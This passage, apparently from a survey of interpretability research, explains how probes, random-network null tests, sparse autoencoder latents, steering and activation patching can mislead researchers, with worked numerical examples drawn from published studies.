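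Several principal components, the directions along which the averaged activations vary most, correlated with sentiment at p < 0.05. A simple probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on reviews it was not trained on.

The correlations could be accidents, as with the salmon, since one test in 20 passes this threshold by chance. The probe probably succeeds for a different reason. A random network still turns different words into different vectors, so the average for a review full of "terrible" differs from the average for one full of "wonderful". The probe can learn this difference, which also holds for new reviews because it comes from the text rather than from anything the network has learned.

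### Four ways an explanation can fail

Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a simplified model of the network, to be judged by how well it answers a chosen set of questions. They write its average error as

$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(C),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

Here $C$ is the network together with its inputs, $q$ is a question about it, and $\mu$ sets how often each question comes up. $S_e(q)$ is explanation $e$'s answer to $q$, and $D$ measures how far that answer is from the true one. The researcher also has to choose which explanations to consider. With a linear probe, the researcher considers every linear classifier, the question is which label goes with an activation, and the error is the probe's classification loss.

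The paper's first version traced most failures to non-identifiability, where the evidence fits more than one explanation. A revised version lists it as one of four failure modes. The examples below apply all four to probes and latents.

**Estimation error** comes from having too little data. Each layer of the standard BERT model has 768 dimensions, so a linear probe can normally fit any labelling of 300 reviews perfectly, even a random one. Its accuracy on the reviews used to train it is therefore worthless as evidence. Testing on new reviews removes this problem, but a small test set still gives a noisy result.

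**Misspecification** means that none of the explanations considered is right. If a model represents the days of the week in a circle, a linear probe that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 will make systematic errors, because Sunday (7) lies next to Monday (1). A researcher might wrongly conclude that the model represents the days poorly.

Collecting more data of the same kind does not resolve **non-identifiability**. If two latents always fire together at the same strength, a probe that uses only the first, one that uses only the second, and one that splits the weight equally between them will make identical predictions, so the data cannot show which latent captures the concept. Interventions can have the same problem when a network has two pathways that each suffice for a behaviour, because an explanation that includes only one of them reproduces the behaviour just as well. Méloux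 and colleagues show that removing single components can settle such a case when researchers know which ones to remove. Finding those components in a large network is an unsolved problem.

**A test can measure something other than what is claimed**, even when the measurement is perfect. A probe measures whether a concept can be read from a network's activations, but the claim is often that the network uses the concept. Méloux and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Ravichander and colleagues, which found that probes can detect properties that a network inherits from its word embeddings (the vectors it assigns to tokens at the start) but never uses.

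### Testing against null models

The paper's remedy for dead-salmon results is a hypothesis test. In the case of a probe, it goes as follows:

1. Choose a number that measures success, such as the probe's accuracy on new examples.
2. Calculate it for the trained network. Call the result $T_{\text{obs}}$.
3. Make $B$ null models, for example by giving the same architecture new random weights $B$ times.
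4. Repeat the whole analysis on each null model, including training a new probe, to get $T^{(1)}_{\text{null}}, \dots, T^{(B)}_{\text{null}}$.
5. Count how many null models do at least as well as the trained network, and calculate

$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\{T^{(b)}_{\text{null}}\ge T_{\text{obs}}\}}{B+1}.$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A small $\hat p$ means null models rarely match the trained network.

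Suppose a probe on a trained network classifies 72% of 1,000 new reviews correctly. Guessing would give 50% on average, with a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the probe is almost 14 standard errors better than guessing. Suppose also that the same analysis is run on 99 networks with random weights, and six of them reach 72% or more. Then $\hat p$ = (1 + 6)/(99 + 1) = 0.07, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. The probe certainly detects something, but these results are not good evidence that training explains its accuracy.

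The numerator includes a 1 because the trained network counts as one of the $B+1$ candidates. If training made no difference, its result would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, and would come first with probability $1/(B+1)$. Without the 1, the formula would give a p-value of zero whenever the trained network came first. Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, show how misleading this can be in genetics. If researchers test 30,000 genes against 1,000 random shufflings each, about 30 genes will get a p-value of exactly zero even if none has any effect. No correction for multiple tests can remove these, because zero is below any threshold. Testing every latent in a large dictionary would cause the same problem.

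The choice of null model matters as much as the formula. Méloux and colleagues mention three:

| Null model | What it keeps | What a result that beats it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The architecture, inputs and labels | The text and the architecture alone explain the result |
| Randomly rotated activations | All distances and angles between activations | Any other set of axes would have done as well |
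| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The probe succeeded by luck or by overfitting |

Shuffling the labels would not have revealed that the BERT was random if its probe was picking up sentiment from the words, since the probe would do better with the true labels than with shuffled ones. Rotating the activations does little to test an ordinary linear probe on raw activations, because rotating the probe's weights to match gives the same predictions. Rotation is useful for testing claims about single neurons, which depend on the particular axes.

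### What remained of the probing results

In the paper's first version, Méloux and colleagues applied the test to three common probing tasks, with 20 randomised networks for each.

The sentiment test used 1,000 film reviews and a linear probe on every layer of BERT. Every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but none differed significantly from the random networks. The trained model's advantage over them grew in the later layers, however.

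With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so a layer could pass only by beating all 20. A single lucky random network would have raised its p-value to 0.095. Training may still have taught BERT something about sentiment, but beating random guessing was poor evidence that it had.

The results were more positive for grammar, where the probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, in 500 sentences. Only BERT's middle layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they had beaten a baseline that always picks the most common answer. The middle layers' result is also less secure than it looks, because the researchers tested many layers. A Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers would require p-values below about 0.004, which this test can't produce with fewer than 239 random networks.

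The third task was to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small language model Pythia-160m. The null models kept the trained word embeddings and had random weights only in the later layers. The embeddings alone explained about 12% of the variation in location, roughly 100 standard deviations better than random guessing. A researcher who compared the probe only with guessing might have credited the whole network with geographic information that was already partly present in the embeddings. But by the final layers, the trained model beat the null models by about 25 standard deviations, so its later layers had learned something about geography too.

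Some findings disappeared under this test, others shrank and a few held up. Researchers have since compared sparse autoencoders with random baselines in a similar way, also with mixed results.

### Objections

Méloux and colleagues themselves call correcting dead-salmon results "a very low bar". A probe could do better on the trained network than on every random network and still detect angry language rather than negative reviews, or find information the network never uses. Passing the test shows that training affected the result, but not that the researcher has described the effect correctly.

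Others worry that strict tests would stifle exploration. In *Reflections on Qualitative Research*, Olah and Jermyn argue that interpretability is too young to know which hypotheses to test, and that a precise measurement of the wrong thing only looks rigorous. In their work, summary statistics made a change to dictionary training look promising until they inspected the latents. Like *Zoom In*, they cite the discovery of cells. Robert Hooke's drawings were convincing without a significance test, even if he had looked at hundreds of duller things first, because they had the "signal of structure", a pattern too complex to be noise or a product of the instrument.

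This is a weaker defence of galleries than of other qualitative evidence, such as the weights between curve detectors, which are part of the network and don't depend on any particular image. Olah and Jermyn say the structure must not come from a source other than the network, and they concede that some saliency maps mostly reflect the original image. The passages in a gallery also have plenty of structure before any network processes them, so by Olah and Jermyn's standard, a gallery needs a further argument or experiment to show that its pattern comes from the network. The critics accept exploration too. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition essential for finding hypotheses and object only to leaving those hypotheses untested.

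A random network may also contain real structure. Adebayo and colleagues point out that untrained image networks can be surprisingly useful because their architecture already suits images. An explanation that fits both a trained and a random network might therefore correctly describe something they share. The sentiment information in the random BERT network, for example, was probably real. If a trained network does no better than a random one on these tests, that undermines the claim that it learned the feature in training. But a latent that fires only on dashboards is still correctly labelled "dashboard", even in a random network.

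Méloux and colleagues also describe a deeper disagreement about what an explanation is for. One view, which they associate with mechanistic interpretability, is that a network runs one true algorithm and the researcher's job is to discover it. They favor the pragmatic view that different purposes call for different explanations, and that a good one helps people predict, change and control the network. They still hold that how well an explanation does is a matter of fact once a researcher has fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. They call their framework tentative and invite others to improve it.

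## The case for interventions and practical usefulness

Probes and galleries show what information is present in a network, but not whether the network uses it. Some researchers accept only interventions as evidence of use. They change a feature inside the network and check whether the output changes as the feature's label predicts. Others judge a dictionary by whether it does a job better than simpler tools. A latent can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, increasing its activation might make a model write about baseball, but asking the model to write about baseball might work better.

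### Information a network carries but doesn't use

Each layer computes its activation from the input and may keep information that later layers don't use. Suppose a layer's activation is (*a*, *b*), where *a* tracks sentiment and *b* tracks tense, and the network's output is 1 × *a* + 0 × *b*. A probe can read the tense perfectly from this layer, but changing *b* never changes the output.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, set up a situation like this on purpose. Their networks learned natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. From a standard dataset, the researchers kept only the pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense can't help a network sort these pairs, because it never varies. They trained networks on these 69,652 pairs and on equally large samples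 of the full dataset, and then probed both for tense on separate sentences. They did the same for whether the subject and the object were singular or plural. These are the probes' accuracies for one of the four network designs, where guessing would give 50%:

| Property | Property varied in training | Property held constant in training |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
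| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Holding the property constant lowered the probe's accuracy by no more than 2.6 percentage points in any of the four designs. Much of the information came from the networks' word embeddings, which had already been trained on other text. When the same design started from random embeddings, the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%.

This shows that a network can encode a property its task doesn't require. The network may still use that property, since one trained only on past-tense sentences might respond differently to a present-tense one. The automatic filter for tense also agreed with an existing set of labels on only about 89% of sentences.

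Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use more directly by erasing a property from BERT's last layer and measuring how well BERT could still predict words. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the directions the classifier relies on. For a single direction $w$ of length one, this replaces each activation $h$ with $h-(w\cdot h)\,w$.
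3. Train a new classifier on what remains, remove its directions too, and repeat until a classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer.
4. Pass the altered activations to the part of BERT that predicts words.

For example, if $h$ = (3, 1) and $w$ = (0.6, 0.8), then $w\cdot h$ is 2.6, and subtracting $2.6w$ from $h$ gives the altered activation (1.44, −1.08). Its product with $w$ is zero, so a classifier that uses only that direction gets no information from it.

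Erasing any large part of an activation does damage, so the researchers also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison. Before any removal, BERT's word accuracy was about 94%, which is so high because BERT could see the words it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy (most common answer) | Directions removed | Word accuracy, property removed | Word accuracy, random directions removed |
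|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that can be decoded but isn't used. Probes found them easily, yet erasing them made word prediction very slightly better. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use them in earlier layers instead. When BERT had to predict hidden words, as it did in training, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for erasing random directions. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries a little.

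Part of speech matters, since erasing it did far more damage than erasing random directions. The evidence for grammatical role is much weaker than the fall in accuracy from 94% to 7% suggests, because removing 738 random directions from BERT's 768-dimensional activations did nearly as much harm. For hidden words, removing grammatical role and removing random directions both left accuracy at 4.7%.

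Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe detected a property and how much BERT depended on it (p = 0.87). With six properties, the study could have detected only a very strong correlation, but the result for phrase boundaries is enough to show that a model does not necessarily use a property that a probe detects well.

Erasing a property can also erase others that correlate with it. To check for this, the researchers supplied the true labels as an extra input and retrained the output layer. For fine-grained parts of speech, word accuracy recovered to 92.7%. Some of that recovery came from the extra input and retraining, which added three or four points even when nothing had been erased.

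### Removing and raising a latent

A dictionary allows a narrower intervention than erasing hundreds of directions. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, write out the method that Templeton and colleagues used on Claude. The researcher sets one latent to a chosen value $\alpha$, rebuilds the activation from the dictionary, and adds back the part of the original activation that the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. Everything except the chosen latent cancels out, which leaves

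$$x' = x + (\alpha - h_i)\,d_i,$$

where $h_i$ is the latent's normal value and $d_i$ its direction. Setting $\alpha$ to zero removes the latent, and a large $\alpha$ raises it. Without the added-back error, the network would also receive all of the dictionary's mistakes, and the researcher couldn't tell their effect from the latent's.

Removing a latent has no effect on inputs where it doesn't fire. For example, the French latent in the earlier made-up dictionary missed a French comment in computer code, so removing it there would leave any information about French in the activation. If the output doesn't change, it could mean that the network doesn't use the feature, that the latent missed it, or that other latents contain the same information.

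Raising a latent avoids this problem, but it can push the activation to values no real input would produce. And a latent that detects a concept well may be a poor way to produce it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores the two roles separately. A latent's input score compares the tokens it promotes with the text that activates it, and its output score compares those tokens with the text the model writes when the latent is raised. Latents with high output scores were much better for steering (pushing a model's output toward a concept), while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant. Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script latent both detected and produced the script, but a gallery of activating passages can only show detection.

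### Testing labels by intervention

The same idea can test whether a written label is right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) examined labels that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI had used GPT-4 to write for about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They began by sampling 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with the best labels, those with an autointerp score of at least 0.8.

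They first tested the labels without intervening. A language model listed 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put them into sentences. The researchers then searched a large body of text for other phrases that made the neuron fire. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the phrases that fitted its label, and only 50% of the phrases that made it fire fitted the label. Randomly paired labels and neurons scored zero.

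High autointerp scores didn't rule out these errors because each score came from only ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but has the label "year 2000 and 2001". Only a passage containing "2001" would expose the mistake. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%.

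For the intervention, the researchers needed tasks that depend on the concept and that the model always gets right, such as completing "The year after Y is". They ran the model on the year 2000 and recorded a neuron's value, then ran it on 2023 with the neuron set to that value. If the neuron holds the year, the model should answer 2001, but if it answers 2024, the neuron doesn't control this behaviour.

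Since a concept might be spread over many neurons, the researchers swapped groups of neurons on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. They chose each group by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept, by how closely the neurons' activity tracked it, or at random. Groups chosen by activity changed the answers far more often than the others. Groups chosen by label did about as well as random ones, except on tasks with numbers, where they did somewhat better. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way.

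Superposition may explain part of this failure, since it would make single neurons poor units to label. But the groups chosen by activity came from the same network and did much better, so the labels were also part of the problem. The result may not hold for sparse autoencoder latents, which are usually easier to describe than neurons.

Huang and colleagues also question whether ordinary language is precise enough for labeling neurons. One label is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether the neuron should fire on a question mark. More than 30% of the labels contain the phrase "related to". A researcher has to decide what such a label predicts before an experiment can show it to be wrong.

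### How an intervention can mislead

Even an intervention that changes the output exactly as expected doesn't prove that the network normally uses the feature. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a tiny network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h=(x,0,x)$, and computes its output as $0h_1+2h_2+1h_3$, which equals $x$. The first hidden value contains the input, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries the input to the output.

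In patching, a researcher copies part of an activation from one run into another. To patch along a direction $v$ of length one, from run A into run B, the researcher calculates

$$h'_B = h_B + (v\cdot h_A - v\cdot h_B)\,v.$$

Suppose run A has input 5 and run B has input 1, so $h_A$ = (5, 0, 5) and $h_B$ = (1, 0, 1). Patching along the diagonal $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ adds (2, 2, 0) to $h_B$.

| What the researcher copies from run A | Hidden values in run B | Output |
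|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first value | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The second value | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The first and second values | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The diagonal between them | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The third value | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

The diagonal patch leaves the third value unchanged but gives the same output as changing it, so the patch wrongly appears to show where the network stores its input. The activation along the diagonal differs between the runs because of the first value and affects the output because of the second. The patch joins the two into a pathway that the network never uses, and it creates hidden values, (3, 2, 1), that no input could produce. Copying the first and second values in full removes the effect.

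Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John then gives milk to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". Earlier research had identified the parts of the network responsible, and these didn't include a certain block of neurons located between them. The researchers still searched that block for a direction that, when patched, would make the model favour "John".

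They found a direction that cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the rest of the network can't read, the effect shrank to 13.5%. When they patched the whole block, the model became slightly more confident in the right name. After giving the block random weights, they still found a direction with a stronger effect, so the effect couldn't depend on anything the block had learned.

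The researchers also found a direction that passed these checks. It lay in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Patching it reduced the preference by 140.7%, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. The reduction was still 127.5% after they removed the part of the direction that has no direct effect on the relevant later components, and 123.6% when they patched the whole residual stream at that point.

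Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how the directions were trained and evaluated. Makelov and colleagues partly concede this for the tiny network, where different axes would make the diagonal the genuine pathway. Their case in GPT-2 is harder to dismiss, because it rests on the results of patching the whole block and of randomising it.

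A latent is less exposed to this problem than a direction chosen for its effect on the output, because a sparse autoencoder is trained without information about the output. But the risk returns if a researcher tries thousands of latents and keeps the ones that steer best, or sets a latent to many times its usual maximum.

An intervention therefore needs a comparison, such as changing a random direction by the same amount, to show how much of the effect comes from disturbing the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) extends this idea to dictionaries by comparing them with random baselines. A latent that beats random directions may still be no better than a direction made from a few labelled examples. In that case, the network does respond to the concept, but the researcher could have shown this without a dictionary.

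### Steering against simpler methods

Researchers adopted the practical standard partly because they were impatient with demonstrations. *EIS XIII* (2024), a review of Anthropic's work on Claude 3 Sonnet, calls the work's examples useful for science but criticizes them for not showing that sparse autoencoders are competitive at diagnosing and debugging models. Practical tasks also let researchers test a method without a list of true features, since anyone can check whether the task got done.

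Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) built a large test of this kind, *AxBench*. They took the labels of 500 latents at each of two layers in two Gemma 2 models and treated each label as a concept. A language model wrote responses containing each concept, and the researchers added ordinary responses to make 144 training examples per concept. The detection test also included misleading examples, in which a related word appears in a different sense.

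For steering, each method had to make the model include the concept in its answers to unrelated instructions. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it included the concept, on how well it followed the instruction, and on its fluency. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
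|---|---|---|
| Asking a language model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between the average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| The latent whose label names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| The latent that best separates the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
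| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

The dictionary did worse than simple methods on both tasks. Its detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 when the researchers chose the latent using training examples instead of its label. Much of the shortfall in detection therefore came from bad labels, and a better latent was usually available. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. Even so, the improved score is only slightly above the 0.914 achieved by counting words, which requires no access to the network.

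Better labels don't explain the steering result as easily, because the latents that were better at detecting concepts were slightly worse at steering. The linear probe showed a sharper contrast, ranking among the best methods for detection and among the worst for steering. The gap between the dictionary and the closest competing method is smaller than it looks, though. When Wu and colleagues compared scores concept by concept, the difference-in-averages method beat the labelled latent 59% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

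Jørgensen and Hansen revised this assessment in 2026. They replaced the automatic labels with tags, such as "baseball", that users had given to posts on eleven Stack Exchange forums. For each forum, they looked for latents that fired often in posts with a given tag and rarely in others, and kept the best 50 latent-tag pairs. They then tuned the steering strength separately for each pair. On several forums, the average steering score matched the one AxBench had reported for LoRA, although prompting remained better. They had also screened latents for their effect on the output, but found that this made only a modest difference. Many latents chosen only for matching a tag also steered the output toward it, which is good evidence for those labels.

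This shows that a dictionary with well over 100,000 latents contains some that steer well, but not that most do. A random sample of 100 latents with their original labels again scored poorly. Prompting also did better with the new tags, so part of the improvement came from easier concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage" to a model and consider it more useful for confirming labels than for practical control.

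How to choose the latents is still unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that steering with the latents that had the highest statistical scores was suboptimal across several methods and tasks. Latents with directions similar to a probe's tended to work about equally well, which suggests that dictionaries often split one concept among several latents.

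### Detecting harmful requests

Steering might be an unfair test, because companies train chat models to follow written instructions. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published results on detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with jailbreaks, which are text designed to get around a model's safeguards. They thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage on this task.

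The probes had to recognise unfamiliar kinds of requests. An ordinary probe can pick up accidental differences between its harmful and harmless training examples, which then cause errors on other data. A probe limited to a few meaningful latents might avoid that. The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other datasets, with jailbreaks the probes had never seen. They also included requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters without answering it.

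Linear probes on the raw activations were nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. No single latent could separate even the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents handled familiar kinds of prompts but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, where the researchers had hoped they would do better. Training the dictionaries further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The researchers also trained ordinary linear probes on the dictionary's reconstructions of the activations, and these did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts too. These probes had no limit on the number of latents, so that limit can't explain their result. The failure occurred partly because the dictionary had lost some of the information needed for the task.

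The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, citing this result and other groups' failures in steering, probing and making models forget dangerous knowledge, but they didn't call the method useless. Their sparse probes had revealed accidental formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which the team then removed. Even for this kind of task, Kantamneni and colleagues had found that simpler methods could do similar work.

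Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, argues that even a perfect dictionary might not produce probes that generalise better, because there was little reason to expect a classifier to improve when it can use only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable but that such a wide gap implies the dictionary didn't find the right concept, either because the model has no single concept of harmful intent or because the dictionary missed it.

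Another participant in Marks's discussion suggested that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the benchmark's. A latent that captured the model's version would then score badly because of the mismatch. Predicting the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request, would be a fairer test of that idea. But a mismatch wouldn't explain why rebuilding the activations lost useful information.

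### Finding concepts nobody asked for

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the negative results come from using dictionaries for the wrong job. In AxBench and the probing studies, a researcher names a concept and then detects it or steers toward it. Anyone who can name a concept can also collect examples of it or ask a language model about it, so dictionaries have good alternatives for this work. They think dictionaries are better suited to questions where the researcher doesn't know which concept is the answer. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is but not that it makes people click on headlines.

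Movva and colleagues use headlines as one of their main examples. They trained a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of texts, selected the latents that best predicted how much attention each headline received, and had a language model label them. Each label became a hypothesis, for example that headlines about protests attract more readers. This method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word patterns or prompting a language model, and human raters found them more helpful.

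Anthropic's research on how Claude writes rhyming couplets is another example. After a first line ending in "grab it", the researchers found active latents for words that rhyme with "it" and for "rabbit", the word the model then used to end the second line. They didn't have to guess in advance that "rabbit" was the concept to look for. The latents suggested that the model chooses its rhyme before it writes the line, and interventions confirmed this.

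Peng and colleagues also explain why faulty latents do less harm in this kind of work. Suppose a latent fires on only half of the headlines about protests. It would make a poor detector, but a researcher can still use it to form a hypothesis about protests. The researcher can then label every headline for protests directly and test the hypothesis without the latent.

This is a good answer to the charge that dictionaries have no use, and the DeepMind team had already named hypothesis generation as one of the more promising applications of dictionaries. The answer is weaker as a defence of the features themselves. The headline study was about readers and needed only a useful way of sorting texts, so its success doesn't show that any network uses those features. The rhyming study does support a claim about a network, but mostly through its interventions.

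The distinction between known and unknown concepts also leaves out concepts that a researcher can name but has no labelled data to isolate. Marks thinks most of the value of interpretability lies in controlling these. He and his colleagues used latents this way to stop a classifier of people's professions from relying on gender. Deleting gendered words, a much simpler method, later did well on the same task, which he says made him less confident that latents would work on harder tasks.

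Discovery needs strong baselines for the same reason. The headline study had them, but Marks reports that plain semantic search through the training data was a good alternative to sparse autoencoders when teams searched a model for a hidden flaw in an exercise.

The reply doesn't fully explain the negative results either. Peng and colleagues point out that a dictionary's reconstruction contains less information than the original activation, which puts it at a disadvantage in detection. But the lost information also matters for discovery, because checking the concepts a dictionary proposes doesn't reveal the ones it leaves out. If DeepMind's team had searched their dictionary for what the model represents about dangerous requests, without knowing to look for harmful intent, they would have found no single latent that captured that concept.

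## What the strongest examples of a feature leave out

A label describes a latent well if the latent fires on most occurrences of the concept and seldom fires on anything else. The strongest examples say little about either. Suppose that a concept occurs 10,000 times in a sample of ten million tokens, and that a latent fires on 20,000 tokens, including 6,000 of those occurrences. Its specificity is 6,000/20,000, or 30%, and its sensitivity is 6,000/10,000, or 60%. If its 20 strongest firings all fall on the concept, its gallery entry looks perfect. Two other made-up latents could have an equally perfect entry:

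| | Firings | Correct firings | Occurrences of the concept | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent A | 20,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 30% | 60% |
| Latent B | 6,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 100% | 60% |
| Latent C | 6,000 | 6,000 | 600,000 | 100% | 1% |

A random sample of 20 firings would be much more informative. For latent A, about six would be correct, and the chance of all 20 being correct would be 0.3²⁰, or roughly 3 in 100 billion. If all 20 were correct for some other latent, its specificity would probably be above 86%, since a lower value would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But even a large sample of firings can't be used to measure sensitivity, because it leaves out the occurrences the latent missed.

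### One direction, several apparent meanings

The concept a gallery suggests can depend on which dataset its examples come from. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) took the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons in each of four datasets and had people look for a pattern in each set. Neuron 221 seemed to stand for a simple concept in one dataset and a different one in another. On average, the annotators found 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four datasets. Linear combinations of neurons also showed different patterns in different datasets, so looking at directions instead of single neurons doesn't avoid the problem.

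The paper gives two main reasons why the sentences furthest along almost any direction may have something in common, whether or not the direction represents it. Any ordinary dataset contains only a narrow slice of possible English sentences, and sentences with nearby BERT activations tend to be alike.

Suppose sentences are represented in two dimensions, where the first coordinate measures how much a sentence is about music and the second how much it is about history, and consider the direction (0.6, 0.8). In a set of questions from a music forum, sentences range from (0, 0) to (5, 0), so the top examples are about music and score 3. In a set of encyclopedia entries, they range from (0, 0) to (0, 5), so the top examples are about history and score 4. Someone who had only one of these datasets would confidently choose the wrong label. Pooling them doesn't help, because the history sentences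 would take all the top places. The remedy is to show the top examples from each of several datasets separately.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied neurons and their combinations before sparse autoencoders became common. The latents in a sparse autoencoder are trained to fire rarely, so they may mix fewer concepts than neurons do. Some latents have also passed a demanding version of the test. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge latent fires on photographs of the bridge as well as text about it. However, most gallery entries draw their examples from a single collection of text.

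### Do weak firings matter?

The labels of published latents fit worse the more weakly the latents fire. Templeton and colleagues report that their bridge latent fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks, which are at least related to the bridge, but their transit infrastructure latent fires weakly on assembly instructions about which through-holes to use for particular parts.

A feature's weak activations could have several explanations. The model might use a weak activation to represent low confidence, or the concept might have central and marginal examples. The dictionary might separate features imperfectly, directions that aren't quite perpendicular might interfere with each other, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that is easier to see at low activations. Weak activations would be meaningful under the first two explanations, whereas a wrong label would mean that the gallery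 was misleading.

Templeton and colleagues aren't very worried about poor specificity at the lowest activations. They found that rounding weak activations down to zero can improve specificity without making the reconstruction much worse, and they argue that the largest activations affect the model's behaviour most.

*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects to naming a latent after its strongest examples. Judging by eye from the published graph, it estimates that the bridge label fits fewer than 10% of the latent's firings, and that the text behind a typical firing has nothing to do with the bridge. This matters little for steering a model by setting the latent to ten times its maximum, but a great deal for shutting a system down whenever a "code error" latent fires, because most of the alarms could be false.

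A higher threshold would remove many false alarms but would also miss more real cases. Suppose latent A's firings are distributed like this:

| Count a firing only above | Firings | Correct firings | Specificity | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 6,000 | 30% | 60% |
| 3 | 5,000 | 3,980 | 80% | 40% |
| 8 | 1,000 | 980 | 98% | 10% |

In the discussion below the review, one commenter proposes weighting each firing by its strength, as the study of curve detectors did. If latent A's firings average 10 in the strongest group, 5 in the middle one and 1 in the weakest, the weighted specificity is about 60%, twice the unweighted figure. The weak firings still make up a third of the latent's total activation, because there are so many of them. The commenter also points out that removing weak activations harms a model's predictions, though less than removing strong ones does. If later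 layers use the weak firings, a label that fits only the strong ones leaves part of what the latent does unexplained.

The two sides mostly disagree about which firings a label has to cover. A gallery can let readers decide by showing samples from the whole activation range, as Bricken and colleagues did for their ratings, but it also needs to state how many firings each sample represents. Evenly spaced intervals give the strongest 1,000 firings as much space as the weakest 15,000, and the review asks Anthropic to print the share of firings next to each interval.

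### Near misses

Specificity also depends on the text a researcher uses to measure it. Latent A fires wrongly on 14,000 of the 9,990,000 tokens without the concept, or 0.14%. Suppose a researcher tests it on a balanced set of 10,000 occurrences of the concept and 10,000 random other tokens. It will fire correctly 6,000 times and wrongly about 14 times, so its specificity will appear to be 99.8%. This figure is so high because the balanced set leaves out almost all the tokens on which the latent could fire wrongly.

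Random tokens are also easy negatives, since few of them resemble the concept. Near misses, which share the obvious traits of the gallery examples but lack the concept in the label, are much harder. Templeton and colleagues tested a near miss for the label "error in code" with the misspelling "rihgt" in English prose, and the latent correctly did not activate.

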